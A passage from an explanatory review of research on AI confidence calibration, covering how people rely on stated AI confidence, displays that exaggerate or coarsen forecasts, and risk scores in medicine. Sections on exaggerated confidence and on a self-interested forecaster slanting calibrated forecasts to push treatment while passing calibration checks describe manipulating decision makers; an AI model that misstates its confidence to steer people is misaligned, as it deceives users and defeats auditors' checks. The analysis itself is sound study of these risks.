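In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People believed explanations more when the wording was confident, as they should if the wording is accurate. They also believed longer explanations more, even though the extra text didn't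 help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This result comes from selecting among existing ratings, so people might respond differently if they regularly used a chatbot that worded its answers this way.

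Knowing better when to doubt the model did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most weren't experts in the subjects, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. They had no good alternative to the model's answer when its confidence was low. Better information about confidence improves a decision only if people have such an alternative, such as looking up the answer or asking an expert.

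People also respond strongly to simple confidence labels. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After a first attempt at each puzzle, people saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. People's accuracy rose by 20 points when the label matched the answer (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one) and by 2 points when the label was reversed.

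Fregosi and colleagues call these the calibrated and miscalibrated conditions, but even a calibrated AI is sometimes confidently wrong. All participants saw both conditions from the same AI. Its confidence label matched whether its answer was right on eight puzzles and misled on seven, so the labels were almost uninformative overall. The 18-point difference therefore shows how closely people follow a label, not how much they would gain from a calibrated AI. They followed the label closely even when it was unhelpful. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they were much more likely to reject the AI's answer than accept it if the label was low, and much more likely to accept it than reject it if the label was high.

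### Confidence that is ten points out

A numerical forecast leaves no wording to interpret, but a wrong number can still mislead people. Suppose someone is 75 percent sure that a photo shows New York, and an AI says Chicago with 80 percent confidence. If the two judgments are independent, the person should choose the answer more likely to be right. A person who trusts the AI's number will switch to Chicago. But if only 70 percent of the answers the AI gives with that confidence are right, the person should stay with New York.

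Two online experiments, with 126 people in each, tested how people respond when an AI's confidence is too high or too low. Participants decided whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70 percent of the photos in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60 percent for one group, 70 percent for another and 80 percent for the third. In the first experiment, participants never learned which answers were right. In the second, the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them the correct answers during ten practice photos.

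| Average stated confidence | Accuracy gain, not told | Accuracy gain, told | Advice adopted, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points | 45% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points | 59% |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 46% |

When the AI's confidence was ten points too high or too low, people were about 5 points less accurate than with a calibrated AI, which removed roughly two-fifths of its benefit. Overconfidence led them to accept more wrong answers, and underconfidence led them to reject more right ones. Few people in the first experiment noticed anything wrong with the numbers. The AI still helped all three groups. People were right on about 65 percent of such photos without help, so someone who always accepted the AI's answers would have gained only about 5 points.

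Telling people about the miscalibration helped most of them recognise it, but it didn't improve their results. Once told, people using the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. People using the underconfident AI also lost trust in it, even though they had just learned that it was right more often than its stated confidence implied.

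The wording of the disclosure may have contributed. The researchers illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90 percent and is right 70 percent of the time, which is twice as overconfident as the AI people actually used. Someone who took the example literally would have corrected too far. But this can't explain the response to the underconfident AI, because the exaggerated example in that disclosure should have led people to accept more advice. The experiments, with about 42 people in each group, were also too small to rule out a real benefit. The disclosure could have improved accuracy with the overconfident AI by as much as 4 points, nearly enough to close the gap.

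A developer who knows how far an AI's confidence is off could correct it before anyone sees it. Some researchers go further and alter the displayed confidence to offset how people usually respond to it.

### Learning from feedback

People can learn to correct misleading confidence themselves if they keep seeing the outcomes. In each of 50 rounds, *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence to the nearest 10 percent. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

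| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

On the reversed scale, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. Of the people who saw this scale, 44 percent failed to learn, meaning their accuracy over the last 20 rounds was 60 percent or lower. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15 percent failed. The difference fits Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's assumption that greater confidence from an AI never makes people less willing to follow it. But more than half the group did learn to use the reversed scale, so the assumption seems to describe an initial tendency that people can overcome with practice.

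Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence into their own belief about its accuracy. Like the formula for radiologists, it uses log-odds:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × (log-odds of its stated confidence).

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how much they respond to changes in the AI's stated confidence. Someone who takes that confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a warning.

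After each round, the person compares what happened with what they believed. The error is 1 minus their belief if the AI was right, and 0 minus their belief if it was wrong. They change b by a fraction of this error, and w by another fraction of it multiplied by the log-odds of the stated confidence. The fractions are learning rates, which the researchers estimated for each person. An example with average values shows the effect of one confident mistake:

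1. Before the first round, b is 0.6 and w is 0.69. When the AI's confidence is 80 percent, the person believes it has an 83 percent chance of being right.
2. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the error is −0.83. In the group with the overconfident AI, the learning rates after a mistake were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. So b falls to 0.22 and w to 0.63.
3. The next time the AI's confidence is 80 percent, the person believes it has a 75 percent chance of being right.

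After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b averaged −1.9 and w about 2.8. At those values, a person starts to believe the AI when its stated confidence exceeds about 66 percent, while the ideal cut-off is about 75 percent. People who failed to learn the reversed scale started with beliefs similar to those of people who succeeded, but they hardly changed w after a mistake. Their learning rate was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for the successful learners.

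### Why people learned in one task and not the other

The most obvious difference between the dot task and the photo task is feedback. In the first photo experiment, participants never learned whether the AI was right, so they could judge it only by whether it agreed with them. In the second photo experiment, they saw the right answers for ten photos. Over ten photos, an AI that is right 70 percent of the time will typically score about 14 points above or below that by chance, which is enough to hide a ten-point gap. Reducing the typical chance error to 5 points would take about 80 photos.

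The dot task was also much easier to learn, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Li and Steyvers's distributions imply that the overconfident AI was right about a quarter of the time at a stated 70 percent and about 95 percent of the time at 80 percent, so participants only needed to find one cut-off between those values. Even the "standard" AI was far from calibrated, since its answers at a stated 60 percent were right about 96 percent of the time. None of the language models in the tests above had confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones so sharply.

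Finally, people in the dot task had no answer of their own, while those in the photo task, as in the card game, had to weigh the AI's confidence against theirs. They could mistake a disagreement for an error by the AI, and rejecting its advice meant keeping an answer they had already chosen. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback were delayed or absent. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out about patients who go elsewhere.

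The two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that people can correct a consistent error when feedback is quick and the pattern is clear, and that a brief warning is no substitute. An experiment that gave people feedback throughout the photo task would help separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the easier pattern.

### When AI confidence spreads to people

People need to judge their own reliability well to decide between their own answer and an AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that working with an AI can distort this judgment. They asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and said each time how confident they were in their own answer.

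The AI was right on 80 percent of its predictions, and its average confidence was 80.4 percent. People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and some of this shift remained afterward. The shift was similar whether the AI advised them, decided with them or decided while they watched. When people learned after each prediction whether they had been right, the shift was smaller, and there was no clear sign of it in the last stage.

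An AI that was almost perfectly calibrated on average could therefore make people's own confidence less accurate. Participants were right only 64 percent of the time. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence level took them further from their own accuracy. For people who were more confident than the AI, moving toward its level brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

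In one version of the task, the team's answer was either the person's or the AI's, whichever had the higher confidence. Teams made more mistakes when the person's confidence was poorly calibrated. In the version where the AI only advised, poorly calibrated people were more likely to reject its right answers, presumably because they were too sure of their own.

The experiment can't fully establish that the AI's confidence caused the shift, because no group worked without an AI or with a less confident one. Most people began below the AI's level, so if practice alone made them more confident, they would have moved towards that level anyway. Li and colleagues reply that some very confident people became less so. But people with extreme scores tend to have less extreme ones the next time, so some of that would happen without the AI's influence. Comparing AIs with high and low confidence would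 be a better test.

People can also overrate what they have achieved with an AI's help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews the evidence, including two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues with 246 and 452 people. Participants answered logic questions like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, those who could use a language model scored about 3 points better than the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Normally, the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. With the AI, this difference shrank or disappeared, so knowing a person's skill was less useful for judging how far to discount their confidence.

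Koch suggests that people judge themselves by the quality of the finished work, even though much of it came from the AI. The review also cites an experiment in which people who overrated their own ability were too reluctant to take an AI's advice. Using an AI can thus raise people's confidence in themselves and make them rely on it less.

### Probabilities or explanations

If warnings about miscalibration don't help, designers could try showing people something other than a single number. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several displays on two tasks. The AI was right on six out of ten questions in both tasks.

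In the first task, people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of patterns. They solved 25 percent without help and between 54 and 61 percent with the AI's answer, whether or not they also saw a probability for each option, a written explanation or a heat map of what had influenced the AI. The differences between displays were small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose when people saw the AI's answer. When an explanation followed, accuracy didn't rise further, but people became more confident.

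The researchers also applied a simple rule to the answers of people who had seen the probabilities. It accepted the AI's answer when the most likely option was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that people weren't using. However, the researchers devised the rule after the experiment and would need to test it on new data.

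The results were different for LSAT questions, which 80 people answered with advice from ChatGPT-5:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

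Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 60 percent, and only the group with the AI's own explanations did better. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations make people more confident without helping them spot errors. One likely reason is that readers can check an argument in a logic question against the text, but can't check an explanation of a historical or scientific fact unless they know the subject. If so, explanations should help most when people can check them.

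The samples are small, with 20 people per display and four wrong AI answers per person. The paper reports identical test statistics for the differences in overall accuracy and in corrected errors, so one is probably a mistake. Even with the best display, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

### Advice with no right answer

All these experiments scored people against a known answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that much of the advice people want from AI has no known answer to check it against. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is badly hurt. Knowing that the tool was reliable about distances doesn't settle whether following it was a good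 decision.

Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the decision maker knows all the options and possible outcomes, even if some probabilities are uncertain. In a large world, some options or outcomes are unknown, and people may not be sure what they want. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have taken the goal of matching trust to reliability from small worlds, such as operating industrial machines, and applied it to large ones without checking that it still makes sense.

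Benk and Sokol give three reasons why it may not. Someone has to be able to say which of the AI's answers were correct. The standard for judging them has to stay fixed, but talking to an AI can change what a person wants. And the options and goals have to be settled in advance, but working them out is often the hardest part. The hiker, for example, could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people with these earlier questions as well as recommend a choice.

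Other researchers think the problem needs to be defined better. Hullman, Kale and Hartline, for example, argue that an experiment can't measure how well people decide unless it specifies what they are trying to achieve. Benk and Sokol reply that this requirement excludes the decisions they care about most.

The hiker's case is not a strong argument against calibration, because the tool answered a question about distance when the hiker needed to know the risk of injury on each path. A calibrated forecast of that risk would have been useful, though it couldn't have guaranteed a safe walk. Open-ended advice often depends on such forecasts. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job may want to know how likely they are to find another within six months. Developers can check these forecasts against what happens to people in similar positions.

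The objection is much stronger when the confidence is in the advice as a whole. If a chatbot is "80 percent sure" that someone should leave their job for more meaningful work, no later event would show whether the advice was right. The 80 percent can't be compared with an observed frequency, so it can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, and the person can't learn how far to trust it.

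## Forecasts adjusted to influence the decision maker

A calibrated forecast is the best number to show someone who takes it at face value, but many people don't. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged whether someone in a photo was over 21. They were right 61.8 percent of the time on their own and 66.2 percent after seeing recommendations from an AI that was right 76.3 percent of the time. A designer who can predict how people will misuse a forecast might lead them to better decisions by showing them a different number.

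Suppose a doctor at the original clinic starts from the base rate of 0.21 and moves only a tenth of the way towards any forecast. A forecast of 0.12 lowers the doctor's estimate to 0.201, still above the threshold of 0.2, so the doctor treats everyone, at a cost of 1.00 per patient instead of 0.80. If the system showed 0.10 instead, the estimate would fall to 0.199 and the doctor would make the right choice for both groups.

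This doctor does no worse with the calibrated forecast than without it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that the same holds for anyone who moves only part of the way from the base rate to a calibrated forecast. If a partial move makes them switch actions, the full move would justify the switch even more strongly. But *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an AI's help can worsen the decisions of people who count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did. They may need to see less of the forecast rather than an exaggerated version of it.

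### Showing more confidence than the AI has

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried exaggeration on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising US cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Their method had three steps:

1. They asked 246 people to answer 32 two-choice questions each by moving a pointer along a scale. People then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move their own, which they did about half the time.
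2. They trained two small neural networks on these data, one to predict whether a person would move and the other to predict how far.
3. They used the networks to find the change in the AI's confidence that should lead to the best final answers. The formula was: displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β, where the log-odds are those of the answer the AI favours. It never changes which answer that is.

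A positive β sets a minimum for the confidence the AI displays. With β = 1, for example, the minimum is 73 percent. The best formula had a large β, so the AI displayed fairly high confidence even when its actual confidence was lower.

The researchers then showed new participants either the original or the altered confidence. In the United States, the altered confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In Britain, where they tested two tasks with 50 people each, final accuracy was higher with the altered confidence, by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

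These conditions favoured exaggeration. The AI was right about 90 percent of the time on paintings and 87 percent on cities, while people alone were right 64 and 71 percent of the time, so almost anything that made them accept more advice would have helped. The "AI" was also the average answer of earlier participants. Such averages tend to be underconfident, so the formula may partly have corrected the advice instead of distorting it. The researchers report an expected calibration error of 0.074, but they pooled the four tasks, which could hide underconfidence on the paintings.

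In the photo experiment described earlier, by contrast, people gained less from an overconfident AI than from a calibrated one. The AI in that experiment was only about 5 points more accurate than people alone, so deferring to it could help them much less. Exaggeration seems most likely to help when the AI is much better than its users and they don't realise it.

Whether an adjusted forecast helps also depends on the user. Suppose someone is rightly 75 percent sure of an answer but switches only if the AI is at least ten points more confident. They will wrongly reject the answer of an AI that is 80 percent sure, but would accept it if the AI showed 86 percent. The same 86 percent would mislead someone who is rightly 83 percent sure and weighs the two numbers correctly into switching. For a person who defers too easily, the AI should understate its confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge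 that their AI can mislead people and don't recommend the method for practical use.

### Showing less than the full probability

A designer can also influence people without giving them a false number. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, replace the probability with a statement that it is above or below a cut-off. The statement is true but leaves out information, so a person who used the probability perfectly could never gain from the change.

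A less precise forecast can lead some people to better decisions. Suppose a lender should approve any loan applicant with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying on time, and an AI gives an applicant a 55 percent chance. A loan officer whose own estimate is 35 percent averages the two, gets 45 percent and refuses the loan. If the officer sees only "above 50", and applicants in that group have an average chance of 75 percent, the officer averages 35 with 75, gets 55 percent and approves. The change can also do harm. An officer whose own estimate is 20 percent would approve an applicant with an AI score of 90 percent, but would refuse the same applicant after seeing only "above 50", because the average falls to 47.5 percent. Whether the less precise forecast helps overall depends on which cases are more common.

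Dreyfuss and Hoong tested it with 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged real past applications, where 66 percent of the loans were repaid on time, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Each specialist made ten decisions with each display.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
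| The AI's probability | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

According to their theory, the cut-off should be 50 percent, because that is the decision threshold when both kinds of error are equally bad. This cut-off beat the full probability by 4 points, or 3 points after allowing for differences between the applications. The other two cut-offs were no better than having no AI. A designer therefore has to know the user's threshold to choose a useful cut-off.

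Always following the AI would have led to the right decision in 82 percent of cases. The AI had all the information the specialists had, so their own judgment could only lower accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that lenders keep people in charge anyway, partly because of legal liability.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a different result when laypeople checked whether statements were true. They measured how often people were right at each AI probability, then used this curve to predict the effect of any display. Suppose people are right 65 percent of the time when they see 0.6 and 85 percent when they see 1.0, which averages to 75 percent. If they would be right less often than that when shown 0.8 in both cases, the designer should show the two numbers separately. The measured curve met this condition everywhere, so showing the full probability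 worked best for any case left to a person. A signal with three levels did about as well.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this assumption fails when the person's information overlaps with the AI's, as it did for the loan specialists. The fact-checkers also knew things that the AI didn't, so an exact number was more useful to them.

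For the fact-checkers, deciding who should handle each case mattered more than deciding what to show them. The best policy let the AI, GPT-4o, decide when it was confident and left the other cases to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those cases added almost nothing. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mix of people and AI would barely beat the AI alone.

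### Teaching with a cautious forecast

All these designs aim to improve decisions made while the AI is present. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) instead tests whether seeing an AI's probabilities improves people's judgment afterwards. In the preregistered experiment, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each judgment, and finally judged 180 without the AI or any feedback.

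The AI was right 94 percent of the time, and participants knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50 percent for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10 percent or above 90 percent for most images. The last group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

With the cautious display, people's calibration error (the average squared gap) fell from 0.063 before they saw the AI to 0.041 in the final test. It hardly changed in the other two groups, which started at about the same level. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

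The novices were far too confident at first. On a curve the researchers fitted to the answers, ignoring a small overall bias, a stated 90 percent corresponded to a chance of about 65 percent before the cautious display and about 77 percent after it. Someone who should act only above 70 percent should therefore have acted on a stated 90 percent only after the display.

People seem to have become less certain in general rather than learning to recognise which cells were difficult. This fits the earlier finding that people's confidence moves towards an AI's. Novices who are right 70 percent of the time have little to gain from imitating the confidence of an AI whose near-certainty is justified. The cautious display was closer to the level of confidence that their own accuracy justified.

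The result may not apply when novices diagnose cells with the AI's help, because understating the confidence of an AI that is right 94 percent of the time could lead them to overrule it. The experiment also took place in a single session, so the improvement may not last.

### Forecasters with aims of their own

So far the designer has wanted what is best for the user. A company that sells a treatment may want doctors to prescribe it more often, and it could also supply the system that forecasts who is ill. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out what such a forecaster would do if the forecasts had to stay close to calibrated. Their model works as follows:

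1. The forecaster knows the true probability in each case. The decision maker sees only the forecast.
2. The forecaster may choose any forecasts, including random ones, as long as their expected calibration error (ECE) is at most some limit ε.
3. The decision maker trusts each forecast and best responds to it.
4. The forecaster chooses the forecasts that give the forecaster the highest average payoff.

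At the clinic where treatment costs 1.40 and an untreated illness costs 5, the threshold for treating is a risk of 0.28. The true risk is 0.12 for half the patients and 0.30 for the other half. With honest forecasts, the clinic treats only the second half, at an average cost of 1.00 per patient. Without forecasts, it would treat nobody, at an average cost of 1.05.

Now suppose the company earns the same amount from every patient treated. Its best plan is to forecast 0.28 for all the high-risk patients and a share x of the low-risk ones. That forecast is just high enough to get them treated, since the model assumes that an indifferent decision maker does what the forecaster wants. The high-risk patients' true risk is 0.02 above the forecast, and the low-risk patients' is 0.16 below it. Because both groups get the same forecast, the two gaps partly cancel, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.16x − 0.5 ×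 0.02 = 0.08x − 0.01.

| Forecasts | Low-risk patients treated | True risk among those treated | Clinic's cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | None | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Slanted, ECE of 0 | 12.5% | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| Slanted, ECE of 0.02 | 37.5% | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Slanted, ECE of 0.07 | All | 0.21 | 1.40 |

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be slanted enough to eliminate the clinic's entire gain from using them. Each additional 0.01 of permitted error lets the company get another 6 percent of all patients treated and reduces the clinic's gain by 0.05 per patient. At the original clinic, where the threshold is 0.2, the company could get everyone treated and still be perfectly calibrated by forecasting 0.21 for every patient.

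Feng and Tang prove that the best forecasts have a simple shape whenever the forecaster cares only about which action the decision maker takes. There are two cut-offs. Forecasts below the lower one are too low or exactly right, those above the upper one are too high or exactly right, and those in between are all calibrated. The forecaster puts the errors where each unit of error brings the largest gain. In the example there are no forecasts that are too low, and all the error is at 0.28. (Feng and Tang call forecasts that are too low "underconfident", but a forecast of 0.05 for something that happens 10 percent of the time is overconfident in the sense used here.)

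They suggest that this result may explain why neural networks often have the largest errors at extreme probabilities, if the training objective is treated as the forecaster's payoff. The comparison is loose, because training objectives depend on the outcome and the theorem assumes a payoff that doesn't.

Allowing more error can help the decision maker. Feng and Tang construct a case with four actions in which the decision maker's utility falls from 0 to −0.25 as the limit on error rises to 0.025, then climbs to about 2.2 at 0.05. Under a stricter limit, the forecaster hides certain cases in a larger group to get the action they want. Under the looser limit, they can get that action by exaggerating, so they can reveal some of those cases. Above 0.05, the decision maker's losses are unbounded.

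### What decision calibration still permits

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, replace the limit on ECE with decision calibration, which requires forecast errors to cancel out for each action. Their forecaster doesn't know the true probabilities and has to learn from past cases. The aim can be benign, since a government agency, for example, might issue forecasts of farming conditions that encourage farmers to grow a wider range of crops.

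As before, users who trust such forecasts have no swap regret. In the example, decision calibration rules out the last two rows of the table, where the treated patients' true risk is below their forecast of 0.28. The clinic then cannot do worse than it would by ignoring the forecasts.

But the slanted forecasts with an ECE of zero still pass. The clinic has no swap regret, because its loss would also be 1.05 if it treated nobody, yet honest forecasts would have reduced its loss by 0.05 per patient. Having no swap regret protects users from being harmed by the forecasts, but doesn't guarantee that they benefit from everything the forecaster knows. Tang, Fang and colleagues prove that, with one user and enough data, the forecaster does almost as well as if they knew the true probabilities and were persuading a perfectly rational Bayesian with the same class of forecasts.

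Checking an expert's past forecasts for calibration doesn't prevent the expert from adjusting forecasts to influence the decision maker. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study a decision maker who trusts an expert only while the expert's past forecasts pass a calibration test. Honest forecasting passes the test, but so can other strategies that benefit the expert more.

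A stricter test would catch the company. If the low-risk and high-risk patients have different blood-test results, an auditor could require calibration within each result, as multicalibration does. The auditor would then find that only 12 percent of the low-risk patients with a forecast of 0.28 are ill. This works only if the auditor can see the blood tests or whatever else the company uses to tell the patients apart.

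### What happens when people find out

Exaggeration works only on people who don't correct for it. Someone who knows the formula that turned 0.12 into 0.10 can reverse it, and people who see enough outcomes can learn to correct a biased number without being told. A brief warning may not be enough, as the photo experiment showed. Feng and Tang note that a decision maker may stop trusting the forecasts if the permitted error is too large, but they don't model this response.

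Unlike exaggeration, pooling removes information that nobody can recover. A loan officer who knows how the "above 50" message works still can't tell a 55 from a 90. Likewise, the clinic could learn how the company slants its calibrated forecasts and still not know which patients with a forecast of 0.28 are low-risk. Pooling is therefore more durable than exaggeration, whether it is used to help people or to exploit them. A competing forecaster might limit the damage, though *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which studies a single misaligned AI, warns that general claims about competition between forecasters are delicate.

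An adjustment that helps one user can harm another who sees the same number. Showing 0.10 instead of 0.12 helped the doctor who barely moves towards the forecast. But suppose another clinic trusts its forecasts and has a treatment cost of 0.55, which makes its threshold 0.11. If it were shown 0.10, it would stop treating these patients and lose 0.60 on each instead of 0.55. A hospital could avoid this by storing one calibrated forecast and deriving a separate display for each department. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends something similar for teaching, with the calibrated probability always available and any altered version openly labelled.

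## Miscalibrated forecasts in medicine and public services

Before a hospital adopts a risk score, it needs to know whether acting on the score is better than ignoring it. Doctors who can't put a number on how good or bad each outcome would be can often still say how high a patient's risk must be before they would treat. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin showed how to evaluate a score using only that threshold.

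### Net benefit and decision curves

Their measure, *net benefit*, starts by counting the patients whose forecast is above the threshold t. Those who have the illness are true positives and those who don't are false positives. Then

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / all patients, where w = t/(1 − t).

The weight w is the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the benefit of treating an ill one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This is a threshold of 10 percent, so w is 1/9, meaning the harm of nine needless biopsies equals the benefit of finding one cancer. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Treating no one has a net benefit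 of zero.

The clinic's threshold is 0.2, so w is 0.25. With its original, calibrated forecasts, it treats 500 of its 1,000 patients, of whom 150 are ill, for a net benefit of (150 − 0.25 × 350)/1,000 = 0.0625. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.0125. The difference of 0.05 equals the earlier saving of 0.20 per patient divided by 4, the benefit of treating an ill patient.

A *decision curve* plots net benefit at every threshold doctors might reasonably use, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. The table gives some points on these curves for the clinic's system after its patients have changed, when the true rate is 0.25 among patients with a forecast of 0.12 and 0.60 among those with a forecast of 0.30.

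| Threshold | Treat everyone | Trust the forecasts | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.201 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.154 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.150 | 0 | 0 |

Trusting the forecasts is worse than treating everyone at thresholds between 0.12 and 0.25 and between 0.30 and 0.425. It is the best of the three policies only between 0.25 and 0.30. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model only if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, and this model would not meet that standard.

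The AUC can't reveal miscalibration, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If someone divided every forecast of a prostate cancer model by ten, the AUC would stay the same, but a man with a 40 percent risk would hear that it was 4 percent and probably decline a biopsy.

### Which errors make a risk score harmful

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated groups of 500,000 patients to find out when miscalibration makes a model harmful, meaning worse than the better of two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. They started with perfectly calibrated forecasts and distorted them in four ways, making them too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate. Every distortion reduced net benefit, but only some made the model harmful:

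- Forecasts that were too low could do harm when the threshold was below the overall rate of the illness.
- Forecasts that were too high could do harm when the threshold was above that rate.
- Forecasts that were too extreme could do harm on either side.
- Forecasts that were too moderate never did harm.

This pattern follows from what doctors would do without the model. If their threshold is below the overall rate of illness, they would treat everyone, so using a model can harm patients only if it leads doctors to leave out some who need treatment. That happens when forecasts are too low, as at the clinic, where the threshold is 0.2 and 42.5 percent of the patients are now ill. If the threshold is above the overall rate, doctors would treat no one, and forecasts that are too high lead to needless treatment.

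A doctor can safely move only part of the way from the base rate towards a calibrated forecast, because if the partial move justifies a different action, so does the full one. Forecasts that are too moderate are safe for the same reason. In the simulations, harm was also less common when the model ranked patients well and when the threshold was close to the overall rate.

Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in real data. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes, which does no good if the tissue is benign. A model built on data from 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue had an AUC of 0.85 in Norway and 0.77 among 315 patients in Indiana, where its forecasts were too extreme. Using the model in Indiana was harmful at decision thresholds up to 0.15 and between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibration removed the harm, although the researchers tested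 the correction on the same patients they had used to make it.

The best-known example is the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, an American model that the British guideline body NICE had adapted. *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012), the comparison with QRISK2 described earlier, found that the Framingham score overestimated ten-year risk for men aged 35 to 74 by about 5 percentage points at every age. A man with a forecast of 20 percent therefore had a true risk of about 15 percent.

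At the traditional threshold of 20 percent, a false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive. Treating 1,000 men whose true risk is 15 percent produces 150 true positives and 850 false positives, so the total is 150 − 0.25 × 850 = −62.5. That is as bad as failing to treat about 62 people who will develop the disease. Collins and Altman found that the Framingham score had no clinical benefit at the 20 percent threshold in men or women, and Van Calster and Vickers describe it as harmful at thresholds of about 20 percent and above. Using QRISK2 instead was equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men with no extra needless treatment.

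Calibration may not explain the whole difference. Van Calster and colleagues give the Framingham score a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2, but Collins and Altman report that QRISK2's AUC was about 0.02 higher in both sexes over the ages that both scores cover. If Collins and Altman are right, the Framingham score was both miscalibrated and worse at ranking patients, so the comparison isn't an example of a better-calibrated score outperforming one that ranks patients better.

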